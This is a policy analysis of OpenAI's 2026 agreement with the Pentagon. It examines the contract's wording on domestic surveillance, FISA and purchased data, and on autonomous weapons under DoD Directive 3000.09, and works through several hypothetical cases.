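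The agreement was also an obvious business opportunity, though OpenAI did not list this among its reasons. A place on classified networks that only one rival had held was suddenly open. OpenAI lacked the accreditation to run its models there, but that same Friday morning it announced a $50 billion deal with Amazon, whose cloud service provides much of the Pentagon's computing. Hvylya presented the deal as OpenAI's means of getting onto those networks.

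OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, but accounts of the talks partly explain it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, Anthropic wanted limits that the Pentagon could not set aside whenever it saw a need, and the terms the Pentagon offered earlier that week did not go far enough for Anthropic. On Friday morning the Pentagon offered to drop the phrases that Anthropic regarded as loopholes, but the two sides still disagreed about purchased data on Americans. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording and relied more on technical controls, such as running its models only in data centres. Anthropic had considered and rejected that arrangement for weapons because a drone can take instructions from a data centre over a network.

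Personal relations mattered too. People with knowledge of the talks told Frenkel and colleagues that Michael preferred Altman to Amodei.

The terms OpenAI obtained make the Pentagon's stated objection to Anthropic harder to accept. Michael had feared that a supplier's safeguards might interrupt an operation. Yet Altman told his staff that the government would let OpenAI build and run its own safety stack, and would not force the company to make a model do a task the model had refused. On paper, this gave OpenAI more influence over a model in use than Anthropic had ever had. In exchange, the Pentagon got the words "all lawful purposes", and perhaps that wording was what it cared about. If it had let one company write exceptions, other companies could have asked for their own.

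### How long OpenAI negotiated, and whom it consulted

OpenAI and the Pentagon settled the terms for classified work in about two and a half days, between the call on 25 February and the call on the night of 27 February. They had been discussing unclassified work for many months, and some discussion of classified work was under way before the ultimatum. But every account that dates the drafting of this agreement places it in that week.

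The best evidence about consultation is a memo Altman wrote on Thursday evening, which Axios obtained and reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). "We have had some meetings to discuss this over the past couple of days," he wrote. He promised more on Friday "with our safety teams before we decide what to do", and a meeting for all staff as soon as possible. Altman meant to hear from the safety teams, but he and Michael had probably finished their rough framework by the time he wrote the memo. There is no published account of what the safety teams advised or whether the terms changed as a result.

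OpenAI held the all-staff meeting on Friday afternoon, just after Trump's 3:47 p.m. post, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), which was first published at 5:43 p.m. Altman told employees that a potential agreement was emerging and that the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract, including its bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, who work on national security for the company, also spoke. One of them blamed Anthropic's failure partly on Amodei, whose blog posts had offended the Pentagon's leaders.

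Staff also heard that the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders was surveillance abroad. The leaders worried that AI-driven surveillance could threaten democracy, but they seemed to accept that national security officers cannot do their jobs without spying on foreign adversaries. That same afternoon, Anthropic's talks were breaking down over surveillance of Americans, which was also the subject of Kalinowski's objection a week later.

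For most employees, this meeting was the only chance to ask about the agreement before it was made, and Altman announced it a few hours later. They could not have read a final text, because he and Michael were still working on the details at 10 p.m. An important phrase also seems to have changed. On Thursday Altman had written that humans should "remain in the loop" for high-stakes automated decisions. In his announcement on Friday night, he referred to "human responsibility" for the use of force, which could mean only that someone is held accountable for a strike afterwards.

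OpenAI had considered some of the agreement's technical terms in advance. A source told Axios on Thursday that the company wanted to keep updating its monitoring, to have researchers with security clearances follow how the military used its models, and to confine the models to the cloud. All three terms are in the agreement that OpenAI described on Saturday. The contract's wording on surveillance was less adequate and had to be amended on 2 March to address purchased data, the issue on which Anthropic had refused to give way.

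The known timetable therefore supports Kalinowski's complaint that the issues deserved more deliberation, at least on the contract's wording. It does not show who besides Altman approved the deal. The published accounts of that week do not mention a vote by OpenAI's board or a review by its Safety and Security Committee.

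## What the agreement says about surveillance of Americans

OpenAI and the Pentagon have not released the full agreement, but OpenAI has published extracts, including three sentences on surveillance from the original text and two that the parties added on 2 March 2026. It has not disclosed what type of contract they come from, and Lawfare pointed out that any analysis is incomplete without that information and the full text. A definition or exception elsewhere in the document could change what the published sentences mean. Kalinowski resigned five days after the amendment, so a fair assessment of her concern has to include the amended wording.

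### The wording of 28 February

The original text lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and then sets limits. In intelligence work, the Pentagon's handling of private information must comply with its own directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose" and with four legal authorities:

- The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. For many kinds of search, officials need a warrant from a judge.
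- The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA and, as later amended, obliges the president to keep Congress's intelligence committees informed.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) puts spying on foreign targets from within the United States under a special court that meets in secret.
- Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, sets general rules for the intelligence agencies, including for most of what they collect abroad. A president can rewrite it without asking Congress.

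The Pentagon has to obey the law whether or not a contract lists it. Listing the laws lets OpenAI treat illegal surveillance as a breach of contract, but it rules out nothing that was legal before, so the agreement still allows a lot of surveillance. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, noted that the NSA had run programmes under Executive Order 12333 that collected data on millions of people. The government had also used a provision of FISA to collect Americans' phone records nationwide for a decade.

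The next sentence bans "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", followed by the odd phrase "as consistent with these authorities". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. An official who files a written purpose, gets a superior's signature and sets a date for deleting the data is constrained, even if the data covers a whole city. It is also unclear whether a phone's location is still "private information" once a broker offers it for sale. The closing phrase suggests that the constraints are those in the listed laws, in which case the ban only repeats the duty to obey them.

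The last of the three sentences bars the Pentagon from using the models for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops as police unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Congress has allowed it in several laws, including the Insurrection Act, under which a president can send troops to put down a rebellion or enforce federal law. The clause lets the Pentagon use the models wherever such an exception applies.

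It also does little to restrict military surveillance that doesn't involve law enforcement. During the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights and anti-war groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The Army labeled this work foreign intelligence.

OpenAI presented its February text as much stronger than this. It said it had made sure the contract explicitly excluded mass domestic surveillance from lawful use, but the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" does not appear in the contract language it published that day. Kate Waters, a spokesperson, said the Pentagon had not asked for help with bulk collection or analysis of Americans' data and that "our agreement does not permit it", according to a news report reproduced on techyes.pages.dev. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher,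 acknowledged that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make legal surveillance possible, TechRadar reported.

### What the amendment of 2 March added

OpenAI described the amendment as adding to the February text without replacing any of it. Under its main sentence, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This closed the gap left by the word "unconstrained", because even constrained monitoring of one person is domestic surveillance. The ban also applies at any scale, whereas OpenAI's own red line covered only "mass" surveillance.

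In the other new sentence, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The February text did not mention purchased data. Covering use as well as purchase is important because many offices can search a dataset that only one of them bought.

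Strangely, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a clause on purchased data so soon after refusing one to Anthropic. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* recounts a partial explanation from Emil Michael, who negotiated with both companies. He said Anthropic's wording would have stopped Pentagon employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit. OpenAI's clause doesn't have that problem, since looking up a job candidate is hardly "deliberate tracking". A less charitable explanation is that the Pentagon accepted the clause because it could still do most of what it wanted.

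The amendment to the agreement protects "U.S. persons and nationals", a narrower group than everyone in the United States. A foreign student on a temporary visa is not a U.S. person under FISA's definition, although the Fourth Amendment protects many such people.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon would need "a new agreement" before its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could use the company's services. In Altman's version, which Axios saw, this would take a "follow-on modification" to the contract. The difference could matter in practice because OpenAI and the Pentagon had just modified the contract over a weekend and could do so again without telling anyone.

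Neither version is contract language. OpenAI quoted the two new sentences on surveillance but said only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" the exclusion of the agencies. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said he did not believe the provision was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work in the war against Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that is partly funded by Anthropic. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told an X user that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place".

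If the exclusion is binding, it is probably the most valuable of the additions. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) hold much of the data that worries critics, and excluding them does not depend on how "surveillance" is defined or what anyone intended. Laperruque also thought the exclusion was meaningful, but he asked whether intelligence staff could use the models while serving on a joint task force, or ask another Pentagon office to run a search for them. OpenAI has not published an answer.

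### Where a judge comes in

The published surveillance clauses do not contain the words "court", "judge" or "warrant". Any judicial oversight in the agreement comes from the laws it cites, and the rules in those laws vary greatly depending on how the data is obtained.

A judge has the largest role when the government wants to wiretap a particular person inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. After the Attorney General approves an application, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The application must describe the target, the facts behind the suspicion, and how long the wiretap will last. Only the government appears before the court. The Attorney General can authorize surveillance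 for up to a year without a court order, but only on such things as channels used exclusively by foreign powers, and only if the surveillance is unlikely to pick up Americans.

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA court their procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the collected messages. The judges review these procedures but do not approve individual targets.

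The agencies had about 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to a target, the message also goes into the database, which officials can then search for that American without a warrant. The FBI ran 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from the 119,383 it reported for 2022. The agreement does not cover these searches because the FBI is not part of the Pentagon, but they show that searching for Americans in data about foreigners is an established practice.

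Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The court had approved the latest yearly procedures on 17 March, and under the transition rules an approval remains valid until it expires. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) explained this before the lapse. Companies that disobey a valid order still face fines of at least $250,000 a day.

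In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. On 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include the renewal.

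If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each of these targets after 17 March 2027, which would increase judicial oversight. But oversight could decrease if the administration authorizes surveillance by executive order instead. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked it to draft such an order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

Executive Order 12333 already covers a great deal of intelligence collection that no court approves, mostly outside the United States. Americans' messages can be collected this way because internet traffic crosses borders. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, argued that the order lets the NSA tap lines abroad and capture Americans' communications there, and that OpenAI's agreement therefore "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance".

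Purchased data has the least oversight. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, the Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search even when they obtain only a few hours of location data from a company such as Google, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). But agencies maintain that these limits don't apply when they buy records instead of compelling a company to produce them. An internal Defense Intelligence Agency memo took that view of *Carpenter*, and the agency bought databases of American smartphone locations without a warrant.

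Laperruque wrote in March 2026 that no independent court had ruled on whether such purchases are legal. *Chatrie* makes the government's position harder to defend, since the Court has now said twice that location history itself is revealing. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up.

A court's involvement also doesn't guarantee restraint. The FISA court authorised the secret phone-records programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The government had persuaded the court that practically every American's call records were relevant to terrorism investigations.

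### "Intentionally", "deliberate" and "consistent with applicable laws"

Critics of the amendment concentrated on its qualifying words. OpenAI answered some of their points, though mostly by repeating its general assurances.

A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentionally" in the agreement was a "get out of jail free card". In surveillance law, "incidental" collection means a by-product, which may be entirely foreseeable. An agency that targets a foreigner knows it will also collect some Americans' communications, and EFF pointed out that the government has for years described the resulting surveillance as unintentional. The Intercept also recalled that when Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, in March 2013 whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Snowden's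 documents soon showed that the NSA did so routinely.

The word also has an innocent purpose. Without it, the Pentagon would break the contract whenever a foreign target's email mentioned someone in Chicago, and no military customer could accept that. A better draft would have allowed accidental contact with Americans' data but banned collection that predictably takes in large amounts of it.

OpenAI has not explained the word publicly. It left the word out of its summary of the amendment, writing that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". When a reporter for The Atlantic asked about the contract, a spokesperson restated the ban but did not answer specific questions, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

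The word **"deliberate"** raises the same problem for purchased data. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only one per cent of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, but it could say it had been interested in the foreigners.

OpenAI responded by pointing to the clause, which expressly covers buying and using commercial data. Brown said the new language addressed the questions the original had left open, but added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies. The clause works well for restricting what happens after the purchase, since nobody can call it accidental once an analyst picks out the Americans in the prayer-app data. But it does little to restrict the purchase itself, because the Pentagon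 could keep the data on a server indefinitely without anyone having tracked an American on purpose.

The analyst's search raises a further problem, because the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data and not searching it afterwards. Carson doubted that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if officials used an OpenAI model to build files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. In its later *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI defined mass domestic surveillance to include "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". The word "analysis" would settle whether such searches count as surveillance if it were in the contract, but the principles are a company policy. They also reuse the word "unconstrained", which had caused trouble in February.

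The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" can be read two ways. Either the Pentagon will obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or it will refrain only from domestic surveillance that the law forbids. Critics feared that the phrase had the second, weaker meaning. Techdirt argued that the laws OpenAI listed define "lawful" in the agreement, and EFF wrote that the government has never interpreted obeying those laws as ruling out domestic surveillance.

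OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. When an X user asked whether the Pentagon might analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". That was wrong, at least in the Pentagon's view. The DIA's lawyers had approved buying such data, and Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had for years bought and analysed vast amounts of Americans' location and browsing data. Mulligan's mistake is worrying because she was a key figure in OpenAI's talks with the Pentagon. If she believed in February that the law already banned the practice, she had little reason to ask for a clause banning it.

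OpenAI also argued that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so a later change could not loosen the limits. None of the published surveillance clauses contains such wording. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objected that contract law does not usually work that way. The argument matters most for Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's directives, which the administration can change on its own.

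If the amendment banned only illegal surveillance, as critics read it, its sentence about purchased data would ban almost nothing, because the Pentagon regards such purchases as legal. Courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the sentence forbids some uses of purchased data that the law allows. Nobody has tested this argument in court, and OpenAI could make it against a classified use only after learning of that use.

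### Three cases

The table applies the published wording to three situations. It leaves out filters, monitoring and the other ways OpenAI hopes to enforce the limits.

| Situation | February text | Amended text | Must a judge approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased phone locations of people at a protest | Not clearly forbidden | Forbidden on an ordinary reading | No, in the government's view |
| An American's emails swept up in foreign collection | Allowed if the collection was lawful | Largely still allowed, but not for intelligence agencies | Only the yearly procedures under Section 702; nothing for most collection under Executive Order 12333 |
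| A search aimed at a named citizen | Not clearly forbidden | Forbidden for purchased data; open to dispute for intercepted messages | Yes for a new wiretap in the United States; generally no for data the government already holds |

Suppose the Pentagon is sending troops to a city. Officers buy the location records of every phone that was in the main square during a demonstration and use the model to find out where the owners live. This is plausible, since Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities in 2025 to police protests.

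If the officers called this intelligence work, the February text would require a foreign intelligence purpose, which monitoring a local protest does not normally have. Officials might meet that requirement by alleging that the organizers had ties to a foreign group. If the officers said instead that they were only protecting the troops, they could argue that they were doing neither intelligence nor law enforcement. Only the ban on "unconstrained monitoring" would then remain, and monitoring limited to one square on one afternoon is arguably constrained.

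The amendment changes the answer because its new sentence describes deliberate tracking by means of commercial data, and using purchased phone records to find out where protesters live is tracking of that kind. A Pentagon lawyer could object that one look at past locations is not "tracking", or that records without names are not "identifiable", but neither objection is convincing when the purpose is to find people's homes.

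Because the officers would be buying the data, no judge would see the request. To get a FISA wiretap on one of the protesters, they would have to show the court evidence that the person was working for a foreign power, and the law does not let them rely solely on activity that the First Amendment protects.

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Ohio emails a supplier in Turkey whom the NSA is targeting, and the NSA collects her messages along with the supplier's. An analyst at a regional military command later asks the model to summarize the correspondence.

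The February text permits this as long as the collection was lawful and had a foreign intelligence purpose. The amended text probably permits it too, because nobody set out to watch the woman. If the exclusion of intelligence agencies is real, the NSA is now barred from using the model itself. But the analyst does not work for the NSA, and OpenAI has not published whether the exclusion covers intelligence staff elsewhere in the Pentagon.

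If the NSA got the emails under Section 702, a court approved the general procedures but never reviewed the woman's case. No court was involved if the NSA intercepted them abroad under Executive Order 12333.

If an officer asks the model to summarize everything the Pentagon has on a named American journalist, the February text offers her only weak protection, because a search for one person is about as constrained as a search can be. The officer would still need a lawful purpose, but several are easy to claim, such as looking for the source of a leak.

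The amended text should forbid the search, because it targets a U.S. person and is not incidental. The prohibition is fairly clear for purchased data, since the clause covers "use". It is less clear for intercepted messages, where the ban depends on the words "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring", and the government denies that looking up a name in material it already holds is surveillance. So the contract might forbid the officer to search purchased data for where the journalist went last week but allow a search of intercepted messages for whom she wrote to, which is no less intrusive.

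The officer would need a judge's approval to start intercepting the journalist's calls in the United States, but generally not to search what the Pentagon already has. She now has less protection when she is abroad, because Sections 703 and 704 of FISA, which required a court order to target Americans overseas, lapsed in June along with Section 702. The main remaining check on collection abroad is the Attorney General's approval under Executive Order 12333.

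The "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" that Kalinowski described was possible under the February text in all three cases. The amendment addressed this by banning most deliberate surveillance rather than requiring a judge's approval. Read literally, the ban is stricter than her wording, because it makes no exception for court-approved surveillance. But the Pentagon's own lawyers would first decide whether a search counts as surveillance. OpenAI could disagree with them if it found out, but the American whose records were searched would probably never know.

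## What the agreement says about autonomous weapons

OpenAI and the Pentagon added to the surveillance terms on 2 March, but the additions OpenAI published did not change the weapons clause. Kalinowski's objection to lethal autonomy therefore has to be judged against the clause's original wording.

The agreement bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars the Pentagon from having the system make other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval "under the same authorities". Citing DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, the agreement requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

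The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control. The public red line that OpenAI announced with the contract has no such condition and rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". It also omits the word "independently", so a model that directed an autonomous weapon under loose supervision would cross the red line but might not breach the contract.

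Suppose the Navy has a drone boat that searches a strait and sinks the enemy vessels it finds, and senior officials have approved it for use without a person confirming each attack. Using an OpenAI model to choose the boat's targets would cross the red line. But to show a breach of contract, OpenAI would have to find a rule requiring human control of that boat.

The testing sentence also does not fit well with the red line. If the contract barred the model from every autonomous weapon, there would be little reason to set a testing standard for AI inside them. The sentence may only restate Pentagon policy or may have been meant for weapons in which the model plays a minor part, but it covers autonomous systems without qualification.

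In its own list of questions and answers, OpenAI nevertheless answered "No" to whether the deal would let the Pentagon use its models to power autonomous weapons. It based that answer on the contract together with existing law and policy, its safety stack, its cleared staff and cloud-only deployment. The contract's wording alone could not support a flat "No", so the answer depends heavily on what the Pentagon's policy requires.

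### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters this when it was reissued in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. A former official from that office wrote in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine a secret stock of killer robots.

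The central rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this wording had not changed since the first version in 2012 and had been central to the US position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for missing the chance to make the wording clearer.

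The contract instead uses the term "human control", which the directive never makes a general requirement. Read strictly, the clause might therefore forbid nothing that the directive allows, and the directive allows autonomous weapons. OpenAI could reply that "human control" must refer to the directive's "human judgment", because otherwise the clause would have almost no purpose. That reading is more sensible, but the ban would then depend on what counts as "appropriate".

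The directive sorts weapons by what the operator decides:

| Class | What the operator does | Extra approval by senior officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or a specific group of them | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, which selects and attacks targets; can step in and stop it | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which selects and attacks targets | Yes, with one narrow exception |

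A "specific target group" is something like one particular column of tanks, not a model of tank. A missile that an operator sends against the column on a certain road is semi-autonomous, but one that looks for any tank of a given type and attacks it is autonomous.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to select. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A new order could make such a weapon count as autonomous without any change to its hardware, although commanders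 are supposed to get approval first.

The weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed this review, according to Breaking Defense.

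Supervised systems are exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment, such as incoming missiles, as targets, not people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The separate rules on human judgment and testing still apply after a waiver, but the officials whose job is to check compliance are no longer involved. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers and on legal reviews, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

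Testing is probably the hardest part of the directive for a language model to satisfy. Testers have to try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They also have to check that any later software change has not weakened critical safety features, and commercial AI models change often.

In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's finding that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. One of the projects surveyed was for target recognition.

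### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). There were no public reports of a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text was probably still in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without publishing it.

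Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter what the Pentagon would do about those risks. Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He suggested that Congress write the human role into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

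The Senate's defence bill would partly do that. It would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same phrase, and neither document defines it. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo calls for a new four-star headquarters for drone warfare to begin operating by October 2027. Many drones are flown by remote control, but the new command's purpose includes rapidly adopting autonomous systems.

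If the Pentagon loosens the directive, it is unclear from the published text whether the limits in OpenAI's contract would loosen too. OpenAI's claim that later changes of law or policy cannot loosen the limits has better support here than in the surveillance clauses, because the weapons clause cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But the date appears only in the sentence on testing. The ban itself refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the Pentagon could argue that this means the policy in force when it uses the model. OpenAI could answer that it obviously means the dated directive.

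### Human judgment and human authorization

Kalinowski wrote about "human authorization", and this is easy to confuse with the directive's standard. Consider an armed drone looking for rocket launchers. A person could make the decision to use force at several points:

- An operator watches the video and approves each strike.
- A commander approves a mission to destroy any launcher in one valley between noon and two o'clock, and the drone chooses which ones to attack.
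- Engineers decide what the software will recognize as a launcher, officials approve the design, and a soldier switches the drone on for a long patrol. Nobody makes a fresh decision about any particular attack.

All of these could involve an "appropriate" level of human judgment, depending on the weapon and the circumstances. Some flexibility is reasonable. An officer on a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may not have time to approve every shot, and a mistake in firing at a missile is less serious than a mistake in firing at a person.

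"Human authorization" most naturally means the first arrangement, in which a person approves the particular strike. It could also cover the second, since the commander authorized the mission. If it covered the third as well, it would exclude hardly anything, because someone always activates the weapon. Kalinowski's phrase therefore needs a definition almost as much as the directive's does.

Authorization still differs from the directive's main rule because it is something a person does, whereas the rule is about what a weapon's design must allow people to do. The directive leaves the amount of judgment in any one attack to training, orders and the rules of engagement. Operators must use the weapons with "appropriate care", but they do not have to approve each target.

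The Pentagon has described its policy as stricter than this. An official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may be true in practice, but the directive does not require it and expressly provides for weapons that need no operator once activated.

### Does an autonomous weapon need the model on board?

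OpenAI's other main argument is that a fully autonomous weapon could not use its models, because it runs them only in data centres. Such a weapon, it claims, would need "edge deployment", meaning a model running on the weapon itself or on equipment close to it.

This is a serious argument because a drone that depends on a distant data centre needs a working radio or satellite link, which an enemy can jam. As War on the Rocks explained, the war in Ukraine showed how electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted systems and why armies want weapons that can continue without a link. A weapon trying to hit an incoming missile also has no time to send each picture to a data centre and wait for a large model's output.

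But the Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the software runs. Suppose a drone with a good satellite link circles over a port. It sends images to a data centre, where a model picks out a warehouse and sends back an order to attack. If no person intervenes, the drone is autonomous under that definition, even though the model is not on board. A delay of a few seconds makes no difference, because a warehouse does not move. This was essentially why Anthropic had rejected keeping models in the cloud as a safeguard for weapons.

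A cloud model can also contribute before the drone takes off. It might list targets, plan the route or write software for the drone's own computer. Simpler programs could then carry out the attack after the drone lost its connection to the model. OpenAI might say that its model had not "directed" the weapon, but the model could still have chosen the target.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, whether the model is on the drone is only part of what matters. But the proposal would need a new definition in the directive, and the contract does not contain one.

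Cloud-only deployment rules out one important kind of weapon, a drone that runs OpenAI's model onboard and can keep fighting when the enemy cuts its communications. It also makes some fast defensive weapons impractical. It does not rule out attacks on slow or fixed targets over a reliable network, or the use of models to prepare attacks. OpenAI's claim that cloud deployment "would not permit" fully autonomous weapons is therefore too strong.

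It is also unclear how strictly the contract limits the models to the cloud. OpenAI refers to the cloud deployment "covered in our contract", but the passages it has published contain no such limit.

### A drone that loses contact

An operator is flying an armed drone in search of rocket launchers when jamming cuts the link. The drone keeps searching, identifies a launcher using its own software, and attacks it.

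The drone is autonomous because it selected the launcher without an operator. The defensive exemptions do not apply to a drone searching for targets, so the Pentagon would have needed the senior approvals or a waiver before using it. If the operator had marked the launcher before losing contact, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review.

Under the directive, the drone must end the attack or get further instructions if it cannot stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it has also lost contact, it cannot receive instructions, so it would have to end the attack. But losing contact does not by itself require the drone to stop, and it may be able to continue if it is still inside the valley and the permitted hours.

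OpenAI's reading of this case is convincing about the final decision. Its model runs in a data centre that had lost its link to the drone, so the model cannot have chosen the launcher. A critic could ask whether the model had earlier planned the search or set which kinds of target the drone should attack first. If it had, OpenAI's technology would have helped to direct the weapon, but the Pentagon could cite the word "independently" to argue that this was not direction in the contract's sense.

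The Pentagon could argue more simply that if the drone passed its reviews, Pentagon policy permits it to attack without an operator's approval, so this is not a case where policy "requires human control". By that reasoning, the weapons clause would not apply even if OpenAI's model were on board. Only the cloud restriction would keep the model off the drone, and OpenAI could give up that restriction in a later agreement without changing the weapons clause.

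For Kalinowski, this is close to the clearest example of what she objected to, because nobody authorized the strike on that launcher. A defender of the drone would say the commander authorized it by setting the mission's limits.

### A target list approved in seconds

Suppose a model in the cloud reads intelligence reports and satellite images and produces a list of 80 buildings to bomb, ranked by importance. An officer looks at each entry for a few seconds and approves it. Aircraft then attack the buildings.

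This is much closer to what language models already do. Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, according to NOTUS, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average gives an idea of the pace but not of how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers can work at once and some of the planning may have taken months.

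Cloud-only deployment does not prevent the model from suggesting and ranking targets for an operator who makes the decision, and the directive does little to restrict this use. If the model counts as part of a weapon system, the system is semi-autonomous because the operator still decides, so it needs no senior review. The Pentagon could also say that a program that writes lists is not a weapon system, in which case the directive would not apply.

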